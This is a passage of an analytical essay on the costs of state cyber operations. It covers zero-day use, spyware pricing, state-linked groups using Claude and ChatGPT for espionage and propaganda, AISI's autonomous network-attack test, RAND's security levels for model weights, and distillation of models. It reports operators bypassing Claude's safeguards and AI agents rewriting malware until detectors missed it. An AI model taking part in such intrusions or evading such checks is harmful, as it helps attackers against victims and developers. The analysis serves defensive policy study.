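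In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) provide broader evidence that doesn't depend on an agency's word. They reviewed more than 500 technical reports and blogs and recorded 352 campaigns by 86 hacking groups from 2008 to early 2020. Two researchers read each report independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Many, but not all, of the groups work for states; FIN8, for example, steals for profit.

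| Software flaws the campaign used | Campaigns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None reported | 190 | 54% |
| Only flaws that were already public | 119 | 34% |
| At least one flaw before its publication | 43 | 12% |

The last row is the closest the data come to a count of campaigns that used zero-days. Most campaigns relied on deception instead, and 252 of the 352 used targeted phishing emails. Groups also exploited the same flaws as one another, and only eight exploited a flaw that no other group in the data did.

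The true share of campaigns with zero-days may be higher. For 38 of the 190 campaigns without a reported flaw, nobody had established how the attackers got in. If all 38 had used a zero-day, the share would rise from 12% to 23%. Campaigns that nobody noticed are also missing, and a good zero-day makes an attack harder to notice. However, security companies may be keener to write about campaigns that used a zero-day, which would inflate the reported share.

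Agencies that avoid zero-days may be choosing the cheapest method that works. They may also own zero-days and save them for targets they can't reach any other way, because each use risks exposing the flaw. Once it has paid for an exploit, an agency concerned only with money would use it freely, since each further use costs little, whereas one that wanted to protect the exploit would still try a phishing email first.

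Joyce's remark supports both explanations, because it mentions ease as well as risk. So does the GENIE budget. The NSA keeps its best exploits for its most important targets, which is better evidence of saving, but it is only one agency and an exceptionally rich one. Many groups in Di Tizio and colleagues' data may have had no zero-days to save. The data can't show which explanation is right, because they don't record how well each victim had defended itself.

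In either case, patching makes an attacker use up something scarce. Di Tizio and colleagues estimated how much this helps by replaying the campaigns that exploited flaws in five common products, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash Player. An organisation that installed every update at once would have been vulnerable to between 22% and 58% of these campaigns, depending on which came first when an update and an attack fell in the same month. If it had waited seven months to install each update, it would have been vulnerable to 86–88%.

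The simulation replays past attacks, so it doesn't allow the attackers to adapt. A state that found the old flaws patched could have tried another method, and more than half of all campaigns needed no flaw. Stolen passwords are one alternative. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) cites data from the security company Mandiant showing that the share of initial break-ins using stolen credentials rose from 10% to 16%, though those figures include attacks by criminals.

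Joyce later moved to defense as the NSA's director of cybersecurity. SecurityWeek's *NSA’s Rob Joyce Explains ‘Sand and Friction’ Security Strategy* describes a policy of publishing foreign agencies' tools and infrastructure so that those agencies don't get "free shots on goal". Joyce had run such operations himself, and he evidently thought that extra work and lost tools would hamper them.

### What it costs to follow one person

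A large budget can cover almost any single target, but mass surveillance may involve millions. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what American federal agents would spend to track a suspect around the clock. They put an agent's time at $50 an hour and left out the costs of equipment and analysis. The last column of the table shows how far $1 billion would go at their prices.

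| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Cost for 28 days | People tracked for 28 days with $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars following in secret | $275 | $184,800 | 5,400 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 | 14,000 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 | 4.2 million |
| Phone location from the cheapest network | $0.04 | $30 | 33 million |

At these prices, the entire $81.9 billion request for the National Intelligence Program would pay to follow about 34,000 people by car for a year. No government could watch a whole population this way, however little it cared about profit. A radio beeper saves labour, but two agents still have to stay in the car. GPS tracking needs agents only to install and remove the device, so following someone in five cars costs 770 times as much as tracking them by GPS.

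Bankston and Soltani were responding to a case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that this was a search under the US Constitution. The two proposed that courts treat a new technique as an invasion of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper, because high costs had protected people before any law did. They also cite a report that after the ruling, the FBI replaced GPS devices in many cases with teams of six to eight agents. The agency was thus willing to pay far more to follow some suspects, though it presumably couldn't do so for all of them.

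The cost of hacking each target can vary in the same way. If operators must guide each intrusion by hand, the number of operators limits the number of victims, which may be why GENIE's managers wanted more automation. A safeguard that forces operators to work by hand again can therefore prevent mass surveillance, even if it wouldn't protect a person the state badly wants to watch.

### North Korea steals to earn revenue

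North Korea is the main exception to the claim that states need no revenue from their attacks. Sutton told Congress in April 2026 that the country uses hacking as a "critical economic tool", mainly to pay for weapons. Citing Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, Sutton said that North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in 2025 and more than $6 billion in total.

They may since have doubled that total in one theft. In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November 2026 that, according to Binance's investigation, the theft followed months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

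Raising the cost of theft should in principle deter North Korea, because a theft that loses money defeats its purpose. But the potential gain can be very large. A plan with a 1% chance of stealing $6.3 billion has an expected take of $63 million, so a safeguard that added $5 million to the attacker's costs would barely affect the decision. Reducing the gain may work better. If an exchange arranged its funds so that one break-in could reach only $50 million, the same 1% chance would be worth $500,000, and the added $5 million would make the attempt a bad investment.

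State-sponsored attackers can also turn access into money more easily than Herley's bank thieves could, because no bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment. They still have to exchange the coins for something their government can spend, so making that exchange harder would reduce the gain from every theft.

So far, costs have not risen enough to deter these thefts. About a third of the total Chainalysis counted came from 2025 alone, though the figures don't measure how many smaller thefts better security prevented. North Korea also earns money by placing IT workers in foreign companies under false identities, and Sutton said it has used AI to make these identities convincing. If exchanges became much harder to rob, it could put more effort into such schemes.

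### i-Soon had margins to protect

i-Soon's customers in the Chinese government needed no revenue from hacking, but the company had to cover its failed attempts out of the $10,000 to $75,000 it charged for each inbox.

Suppose an attempt costs i-Soon $400 and one in twenty succeeds. Each success costs $8,000, so the company makes $2,000 on an inbox it sells for $10,000. If a safeguard halves the success rate, each success costs $16,000 and the company loses $6,000 on the same sale. It has to raise its price or find an easier target, and the police bureau that wanted the inbox has to decide whether it is still worth buying. A safeguard can therefore deter a customer that would never have calculated the cost of an attempt.

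The safeguard should protect inboxes of modest value more than the most expensive ones. On a $75,000 inbox, i-Soon would still make $59,000 per success with the safeguard in place, and it would not lose money until the success rate fell below about one in 190.

The limited evidence is consistent with this. Multi-factor authentication helped to defeat the 2018 attempt on the US Commerce Department, yet i-Soon stayed in business for years afterwards. Many of its targets may have been much easier. *Confirmed Historical Prices* reports that i-Soon charged $55,000 for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry, less than its top price for a single inbox. Ellis describes China's buying as decentralised and based on volume, with customers who accept unreliable exploits because they work against unpatched targets. Such a market does little harm to organisations that patch, but contractors have plenty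 of other victims to choose from, so the total number of break-ins may hardly change.

### Governments that rent spyware

A small state that can't build its own phone exploits can rent them from a commercial surveillance vendor, often with a limit on the number of targets. *Confirmed Historical Prices* reproduces a leaked 2016 price list for Pegasus, phone spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. Installation cost $500,000, and spying on the first ten iPhones or Android phones cost another $650,000. Customers could then add more phones at a discount.

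| Phones | Total price | Average per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.15m | $115,000 |
| 20 | $1.3m | $65,000 |
| 60 | $1.65m | $27,500 |
| 110 | $1.95m | $17,700 |

At NSO's list prices, a government with $1.3 million could watch 20 phones, and one with 50% more could watch 110. NSO recovered part of its fixed costs by charging per target, although each extra infection probably cost it very little. Customers may not have paid the list prices. Mexico's government has disclosed spending $61 million on NSO's Pegasus spyware under 31 contracts, an average of about $2 million each.

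Raising costs should deter both vendors, which have to make a profit, and their government customers, which have limited budgets. But a vendor can spread the cost of an exploit across many governments. Italy's Hacking Team earned about €40 million from 70 government clients between 2003 and 2015, or roughly €570,000 from each. It bought three exploits for Adobe's Flash Player for $39,000 to $45,000 apiece, so the revenue from one average client would have covered all three several times over.

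Phones have become much harder to attack since then, and spyware seems to have become more expensive. Ellis cites a talk by the security researcher Mark Dowd, who counted roughly five components in a full attack on an iPhone in 2015 and ten in 2019. In a leaked offer, the vendor Intellexa asked €16 million for Predator, its spyware, to monitor up to ten phones at a time. That was about 15 times NSO's 2016 price for ten phones, although Intellexa's more generous terms let the customer keep switching to new targets.

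Higher prices have not obviously shrunk the trade. Google attributed more zero-days to vendors than to state espionage groups in 2025, and Ellis concludes that demand absorbed the increase in cost. Ellis also expects the market to split between full exploit chains for a few rich governments and cheap tools for police forces, such as those that unlock seized phones. Governments that can't afford a chain may settle for something like a hijacked cloud account, which Ellis prices at $5,000 from a criminal broker and which may be enough to read someone's messages.

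Lawsuits can add to a vendor's costs too. In 2025 an American jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages against NSO, but the judge cut this to $4 million, with a new trial as the alternative. The reduced award was less than the $5.5 million NSO had charged a reseller for a single contract to supply Ghana.

The licences still restrict what a small state can do. Under Intellexa's offer, a government already watching ten people would have had to stop watching one of them or pay for a larger licence to watch an eleventh.

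## State-linked groups found using frontier models

Governments that can't hire enough skilled operators can rent spyware or use a frontier model for part of an operator's job. The companies that run these models have caught several state-linked groups using them to break into computers or spread propaganda.

### Espionage with Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, detected a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, says the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including major technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Claude ran most of the intrusion instead of just advising the operators, and Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* calls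 this the first publicly known state-backed campaign of its kind. Anthropic began investigating immediately and disrupted the campaign.

A handful of successes in 30 attempts might disappoint a thief. An intelligence service may need only one, if it is the right one.

A second case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and arms companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026) explains that Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence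 service, the SVR.

The operators used Claude throughout their work:

- Before an attack, it gathered public information and built lists of people to deceive.
- During an attack, it ran the phishing operation and carried out parts of the break-in under the operators' direction.
- Afterwards, it extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.
- Between attacks, it checked whether security products recognised the group's malware, and rewrote the malware if they did.

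The group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, and all the development software for a military drone's vision system. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used that access to try to infect the devices of guests connected with Ukraine.

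A third group in the report, GTG-10007, is harder to classify. Its Chinese-speaking operators probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. They targeted about fifty organisations and took personal data from an education company and a Southeast Asian government agency. They also had Claude search for flaws around the clock. It found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and, in one month, more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment.

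Anthropic calls this espionage, and some of what the group collected matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. But Anthropic does not say that a state agency directed it, and reports that the operators focused their hands-on work on victims inside China. They may have been contractors, or students hoping to become contractors. Staff at the contractor i-Soon sometimes hacked first and looked for a buyer later, so the difference between the two may have been unclear even to the students.

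In all these cases, the operators bypassed Claude's safeguards long enough to do a good deal of work. Anthropic says it disrupted each operation described in the 2026 report, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

### Propaganda without an audience

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two sets of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that produced comments and cartoons for social media. It describes no break-ins. The users of one set, who probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients, posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The users of the other set criticised American tariffs and technology policy. They wrote like people in China's public security system, but OpenAI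 couldn't establish who employed them.

OpenAI banned both sets of accounts and found no sign that either campaign had spread beyond its own activity. ChatGPT had refused some requests, including one for personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. Earlier in the year, it refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

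These operators could produce text cheaply but reached few readers. Anthropic found the same in most of the influence operations it studied. Among the exceptions, the operations with the widest genuine reach had state media distributing their material. In the Central African Republic, for example, a Russian operator used Claude to write for a radio station founded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Using Claude saved the operation the cost of writers, but its audience came from the station's existing listeners.

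### Which scarce resource the models replaced

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker does with AI than without it, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. Roughly, speed is how quickly an operation proceeds, scale is how many victims it reaches, and depth is how much the attacker gets from each one. One criminal group showed uplift in speed when it went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. GTG-10007's fifty targets are an example of scale. GTG-20006 showed depth when it spent several days working out how the stolen drone vision system was built, who supplied its parts, and what unannounced product its maker had.

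Anthropic's assessments of uplift are judgements more than measurements, because it can't observe what the same people would have achieved without Claude. It says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but it doesn't estimate how many. Midnight Blizzard was breaking into governments long before it had a language model, so Claude may have helped it less in a given operation than a list of Claude's tasks suggests.

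The models most clearly replaced skilled labour. Anthropic says that shortages of working exploits and of people able to use them once limited cyber operations. GTG-10007 used Claude to reduce both shortages. GTG-20006's operators mostly stepped in when the automated work needed refining. Claude also helped sort through stolen material, a part of espionage that rarely gets much attention.

Suppose an agency has ten operators, and each can manage four intrusions a year. If a model lets each manage twelve, the agency goes from 40 intrusions a year to 120, as if it had hired twenty more people. This matters even to a rich state, since even the Pentagon has difficulty keeping experienced operators.

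The models also saved time, partly because they could work while the operators slept. Money was the least important saving for a state, since using a model costs very little compared with an intelligence budget. It mattered more to criminals, some of whom avoided paying by running their attacks on accounts stolen from Anthropic's customers.

People still chose the targets and reviewed the results. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale. In the budget model, each operation's value stays the same while its cost falls, so an agency can afford operations further down its list.

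### Has AI moved the cost to defenders?

Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion from GTG-20006's malware, that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". In the past, a group had to rebuild its tools by hand each time security companies learned to recognise them, so a good detection rule slowed it down. GTG-20006 had AI agents rebuild its tools repeatedly until security products no longer detected them.

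A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If defenders need D days to recognise a new tool and the attacker needs A days to rebuild it, the attacker has a working tool for this share of the time:

D ÷ (D + A)

Suppose D is 30 and A is 10. The attacker then has a working tool 75% of the time. If the rebuild takes only an hour, that rises to more than 99%. To bring it back down to 75%, defenders would have to recognise each new version within three hours.

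Anthropic's report doesn't say how long GTG-20006's rebuilds took or how often they worked, and it qualifies its claim that attackers can now outpace defenders with "at least in theory". That claim concerns static detections, which look for known features of a file. A rewritten file may still behave suspiciously when it runs. The agents could test their malware only against security products the group knew about, which further supports the customised detection that Schechter and Smith recommended in 2003.

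Rebuilding a tool also recovers only part of what an attacker loses on discovery. A new version of the malware can't reopen a flaw that the victim has patched, or hide the attacker's identity from a foreign government that has already learned it. Say a flagged tool costs $20,000 to replace by hand, regaining access to the victim costs another $100,000, and each use carries a 10% chance of discovery. The expected loss is $12,000 per use. If AI cuts the cost of a new tool to $200, the expected loss falls only to $10,020. For a group that loses nothing but its tools, the same change cuts the expected loss from $2,000 to $20.

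The claim is probably right about one cost, which matters most to attackers who use cheap tools on many victims and don't mind being noticed. The claim is much weaker for a spy who wants to stay inside one ministry for years.

### A hardened network for $168

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, has measured what an attack can cost when a model carries it out alone. Its hardest test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier tests, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

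Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models did original security research, testing hypotheses and building their own tools. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a smaller, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts, then the best result on record.

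At the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani assumed for a federal agent, $168 buys less than three and a half hours of work. It is also about a sixtieth of i-Soon's lowest price for one inbox. But i-Soon had to get into real accounts that somebody might be watching, and AISI's conditions were easier in several ways:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect what a member of the public could do with them.
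- The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The models had less to search but also fewer ways in, because there was nobody to deceive. AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do. That is a fair reading of their technical ability, but the test can't show whether they would go undetected on a live network, which is what a spy most needs to know.

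The low price of each run changes which of an attacker's costs are worth a defender's attention. Suppose that only one run in a hundred succeeds on live, well-defended networks. Each success then costs $16,800 in model usage, which even a small police department could afford. But if one run in ten leads to discovery, the attacker can expect to be caught ten times for each success. At $100,000 per discovery, that comes to $1 million, about 60 times what it spends on the model. The risk of detection is therefore a much stronger deterrent than the price of another attempt, but only for attackers with something to lose.

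### States and smaller groups

People who could never have built an intelligence service also benefit when attacks take fewer resources. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist worked for a month using stolen accounts and had about as many victims as the groups Anthropic suspects of espionage.

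| Group | Description | Organisations targeted | Known successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | A handful |
| GTG-20006 | Russian group linked to Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 | Email from at least eight, among others |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 | At least three |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 | At least 14 |

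Anthropic concludes from cases like these that state and non-state attackers now differ mainly in what they want, not in how sophisticated they are. The table is not enough to support that conclusion. A party's website is probably easier to break into than an intelligence agency, and the number of victims is a poor measure of the value of what an attacker took. Anthropic also notes that the attacks relied on familiar methods such as phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched devices. As Joyce's remarks about zero-days suggest, states had never needed much sophistication against targets like these. The activist therefore caught up with states in an area where they had more people but only a small technical lead.

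Under the budget model, cheaper attacks narrow the gap between small groups and state agencies by letting small groups attack at all, but widen it in the number of attacks each can make. Suppose the cost of attacking a target falls from $50,000 to $500. An activist group with $10,000 could previously attack nobody, and can now attack 20 targets. An agency with $10 million goes from 200 targets to 20,000. The value of the agency's attacks probably grows less than their number, because there are only so many foreign ministries and it was presumably attacking the best targets already. Much of its extra capacity would go on people and organisations it had considered too unimportant to hack, who would face new threats from both the agency and the activist group.

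A narrower gap between states and amateurs also makes attacks harder to attribute. Investigators used to treat sophisticated methods as a sign that a state was involved, and Anthropic says this is no longer reliable. In Baliga and colleagues' model, a defender that is less sure who attacked it retaliates less often. A state may therefore benefit when amateurs start using similarly sophisticated methods, even if AI does not improve the state's own attacks.

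Evidence of a general increase in attacks is recent. On 22 September 2026, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and said that none of the weaknesses they used were new. After AISI's test, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that the progress of frontier models was changing the risk calculation for every organisation.

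### What company reports can't show

Almost everything known about states' use of frontier models comes from the companies that sell them, and each company mainly sees its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. An earlier OpenAI report with the same title, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that investigators therefore get "just a glimpse" of how attackers use any one model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). If one model refuses a request, the attacker can try another, and the company that recorded the refusal may never find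 out.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026), which followed a report in May, covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's own Gemini models. Its subtitle, "From Prompting to Autonomy", describes the same trend that Anthropic found. Independent investigations can also help, as when Microsoft described the attacks through hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026 and linked them to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, two months before Anthropic published its account.

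Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it has found and aren't typical of misuse, so they show what some groups have managed to do, but an average across them would mean little. A company has reasons to select cases that make its investigators look vigilant or its models look powerful, though admitting that Russian spies used its product is also bad publicity. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, warned after Anthropic's report that companies will stop sharing such findings unless somebody encourages or requires them to.

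The reports give no overall figures for state misuse, as Martin noted of Anthropic's September report. The closest figure is the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but one group can hold many accounts, and many of the users were presumably not working for states. Even a complete count of bans would leave out everyone who avoided detection. The most careful agencies are probably over-represented among them, just as they are among the unattributed zero-days in Google's count. If so, we learn more from the known cases about contractors, students and hurried operators than about the best intelligence services.

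The cases may also understate what a state could do with the best models. The cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are less capable than its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos except in one case of illicit copying. Attackers may have used the weaker models because of safeguards on the stronger ones, which Anthropic says greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work, or because the weaker models were good enough.

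## Other routes to a frontier model: theft, copying, open weights and official access

A company that runs its own model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts. These measures don't affect a state that runs a comparable model on its own computers. A state could steal a model, train a copy on the model's answers, or download one that its developer has released publicly. It could also buy official access, or force a company to grant it. Theft has to stay secret until it is finished, copying and downloading take time and computing power, and official access depends on contracts and law. For a large state, these obstacles usually matter more than money.

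### What stolen weights are worth

A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever holds them can run it without the developer's safeguards. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (pieces of words). At that rate, a thief with a stolen copy could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens for the price of training GPT-4.

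The true saving is larger, because these figures leave out much of what a developer spends on staff and infrastructure, as Nevo points out in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. The thief still needs chips to run the model and must know its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. But the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might be able to infer it from them.

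Discovery also does less damage to an operation to steal model weights than to most others, because nobody can take the weights back once they have been copied. If the developer finds out after that, the state risks retaliation but keeps the model.

A stolen model goes out of date. A state that had stolen OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to steal again to get the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra.

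### RAND's five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them.

| Class | Typical operation | People and time | Maximum budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempt | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy opportunity | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1m |
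| 4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10m |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable agencies | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1bn |

Each class has a matching security level. Level 3, for example, should stop most class 3 attacks and everything weaker. The budgets cover one operation and exclude what the attacker already owns. Attackers in classes 4 and 5 can also use a state's powers, such as legal cover for their staff and the ability to intercept communications.

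A rich agency can afford a class 4 operation, whose $10 million budget is about 1.5% of the NSA's GENIE request for 2013. Class 5 operations have budgets of $1 billion each, so the $7.7 billion that the Pentagon requested for cyberspace operations in 2027 would pay for only seven, even if it spent nothing on defence. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, which is not enough for one. Even the most advanced states rarely mount class 5 operations. Whether a developer needs level 5 security therefore depends on whether its model is among the few things a state wants most.

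The framework draws on interviews with 32 experts, who helped assess 38 ways of stealing weights. Many involve no hacking, such as bribing an employee, getting a spy hired or breaking into a building. Eight of the 38 are probably out of reach for classes 1 to 3 but feasible for class 4 or 5. The experts agreed much less about what the two highest classes can do than about the others. Many of those with national security experience said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

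Nevo and colleagues also warn against judging a defence by the cost of beating it from scratch, such as $500,000 for a Chrome exploit, because a state may already have one.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises RAND's definitions for saying that a security level must "likely" stop attackers of its class without giving a probability. The probability matters when several states try. If a defence stops 90% of operations and five states each make one independent attempt, there is a 41% chance that at least one gets the weights.

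### The security of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones. Two people familiar with the matter placed the companies at or just below level 3 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper they were "not even fully" at that level. Reuters could not verify the report.

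Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, since outsiders may not know about some of a company's controls, but it is less persuasive against the main finding, because Anthropic has conceded much the same point. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, places sophisticated insiders and states that use novel chains of zero-days "out of scope" for the security of its most capable models. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could reliably stop such attackers, and that it was investing heavily to change this. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether Anthropic has reached level 3, and nobody involved claims that it has reached level 4.

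The exclusion doesn't cover every state attack. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, explains that the protections are meant to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. Many state hackers use the same easy methods as these attackers, so blocking those methods can at least force a state to use a zero-day or recruit an insider.

Insiders may be the harder problem. Anthropic's safety policy has classed people with persistent access to systems that process weights as sophisticated insiders, and some of these people may work for the cloud companies that run its models. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, some developers' weights were still on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, although this was becoming less common.

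Companies have responded partly by hiring from intelligence agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence agencies to watch for internal risks. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states could put pressure on staff after they join. Placing a recruit through a job application costs a state little, and the cost is hard for a defender to estimate, because the company itself may pay the recruit's salary while they gain access.

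### What levels 4 and 5 would require

Model weights are large, which makes them harder to steal. Frontier models already took up terabytes in 2024, so copying one over a network takes time if the developer limits how much data can leave. Anthropic uses such limits and, among other controls, requires two people to approve access to weights.

Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and an intruder can remove one terabyte a day, so the theft takes two days. If the developer has a 1% chance of noticing each day, the intruder has a 98% chance of finishing undetected. If a limit on outgoing data allows only ten gigabytes a day, the theft takes 200 days and the chance of finishing undetected falls to about 13%. By then the developer may also have a better model.

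This kind of limit makes a theft slower and harder to hide, and a state cannot easily solve either problem with money. But it works only against theft over the network. Peter Williams, the executive who sold exploits to a Russian broker, copied them from an isolated network to a portable drive. Such drives can now hold several terabytes, so a developer also has to control who can enter its data centres and what they can connect there.

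A military agency can disconnect its most sensitive computers from the internet, but this is hard for a developer that sells online access to its model, because the model has to answer millions of outside requests. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) tries to turn the highest security level into detailed requirements for AI data centres that don't slow work more than necessary. It aims for a system that "could plausibly thwart", though not certainly stop, the top operations of the most capable agencies.

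Developers also have to protect the methods they use to build models. Unlike weights, a valuable method may be simple enough to explain in one conversation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's five security levels to these methods. They report that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A state that stole a year's worth of such improvements could therefore train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power.

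At levels 4 and 5, protecting these ideas would require shielded rooms, government-style background checks, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Staff would know only what they needed for their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect such measures to change how a company operates, and think some may be impossible without government help. They also expect protecting ideas to be more burdensome than protecting weights, because ideas are spread across people and documents.

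Much of the cost would come from slower research. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research and stricter security makes that work 10% less productive. The company loses $1 billion a year, which equals the largest budget for an entire attack in RAND's framework. A company that accepts this loss while its rivals don't may fall behind them. Anthropic has accepted a smaller delay. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security.

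The best argument for government involvement is that the company pays for the protection, but much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, so even a well-run company has reason to spend too little. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* also argues for government help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more on their own and that governments should require it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to require developers, and everyone else who runs AI systems, to secure what they control.

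Security requirements would put the same burden on every company they covered, which would reduce the disadvantage of being more careful than a rival. They wouldn't give a company secret intelligence about who was trying to steal from it, which only a government can supply.

### Training a copy on a model's answers

A rival can learn a good deal from a model without seeing its weights. The rival writes many questions and tasks, sends them to the model through ordinary accounts, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model to give similar answers. Developers often use this technique, called distillation, to make small versions of their own models. It is illicit when someone uses it on another company's model in breach of that company's terms.

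In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so looking at accounts one by one might not have revealed the whole campaign. Anthropic's August risk report treats a copying attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts and they make the copy noticeably better at risky tasks. The alleged total is about 1,600 times that many transcripts.

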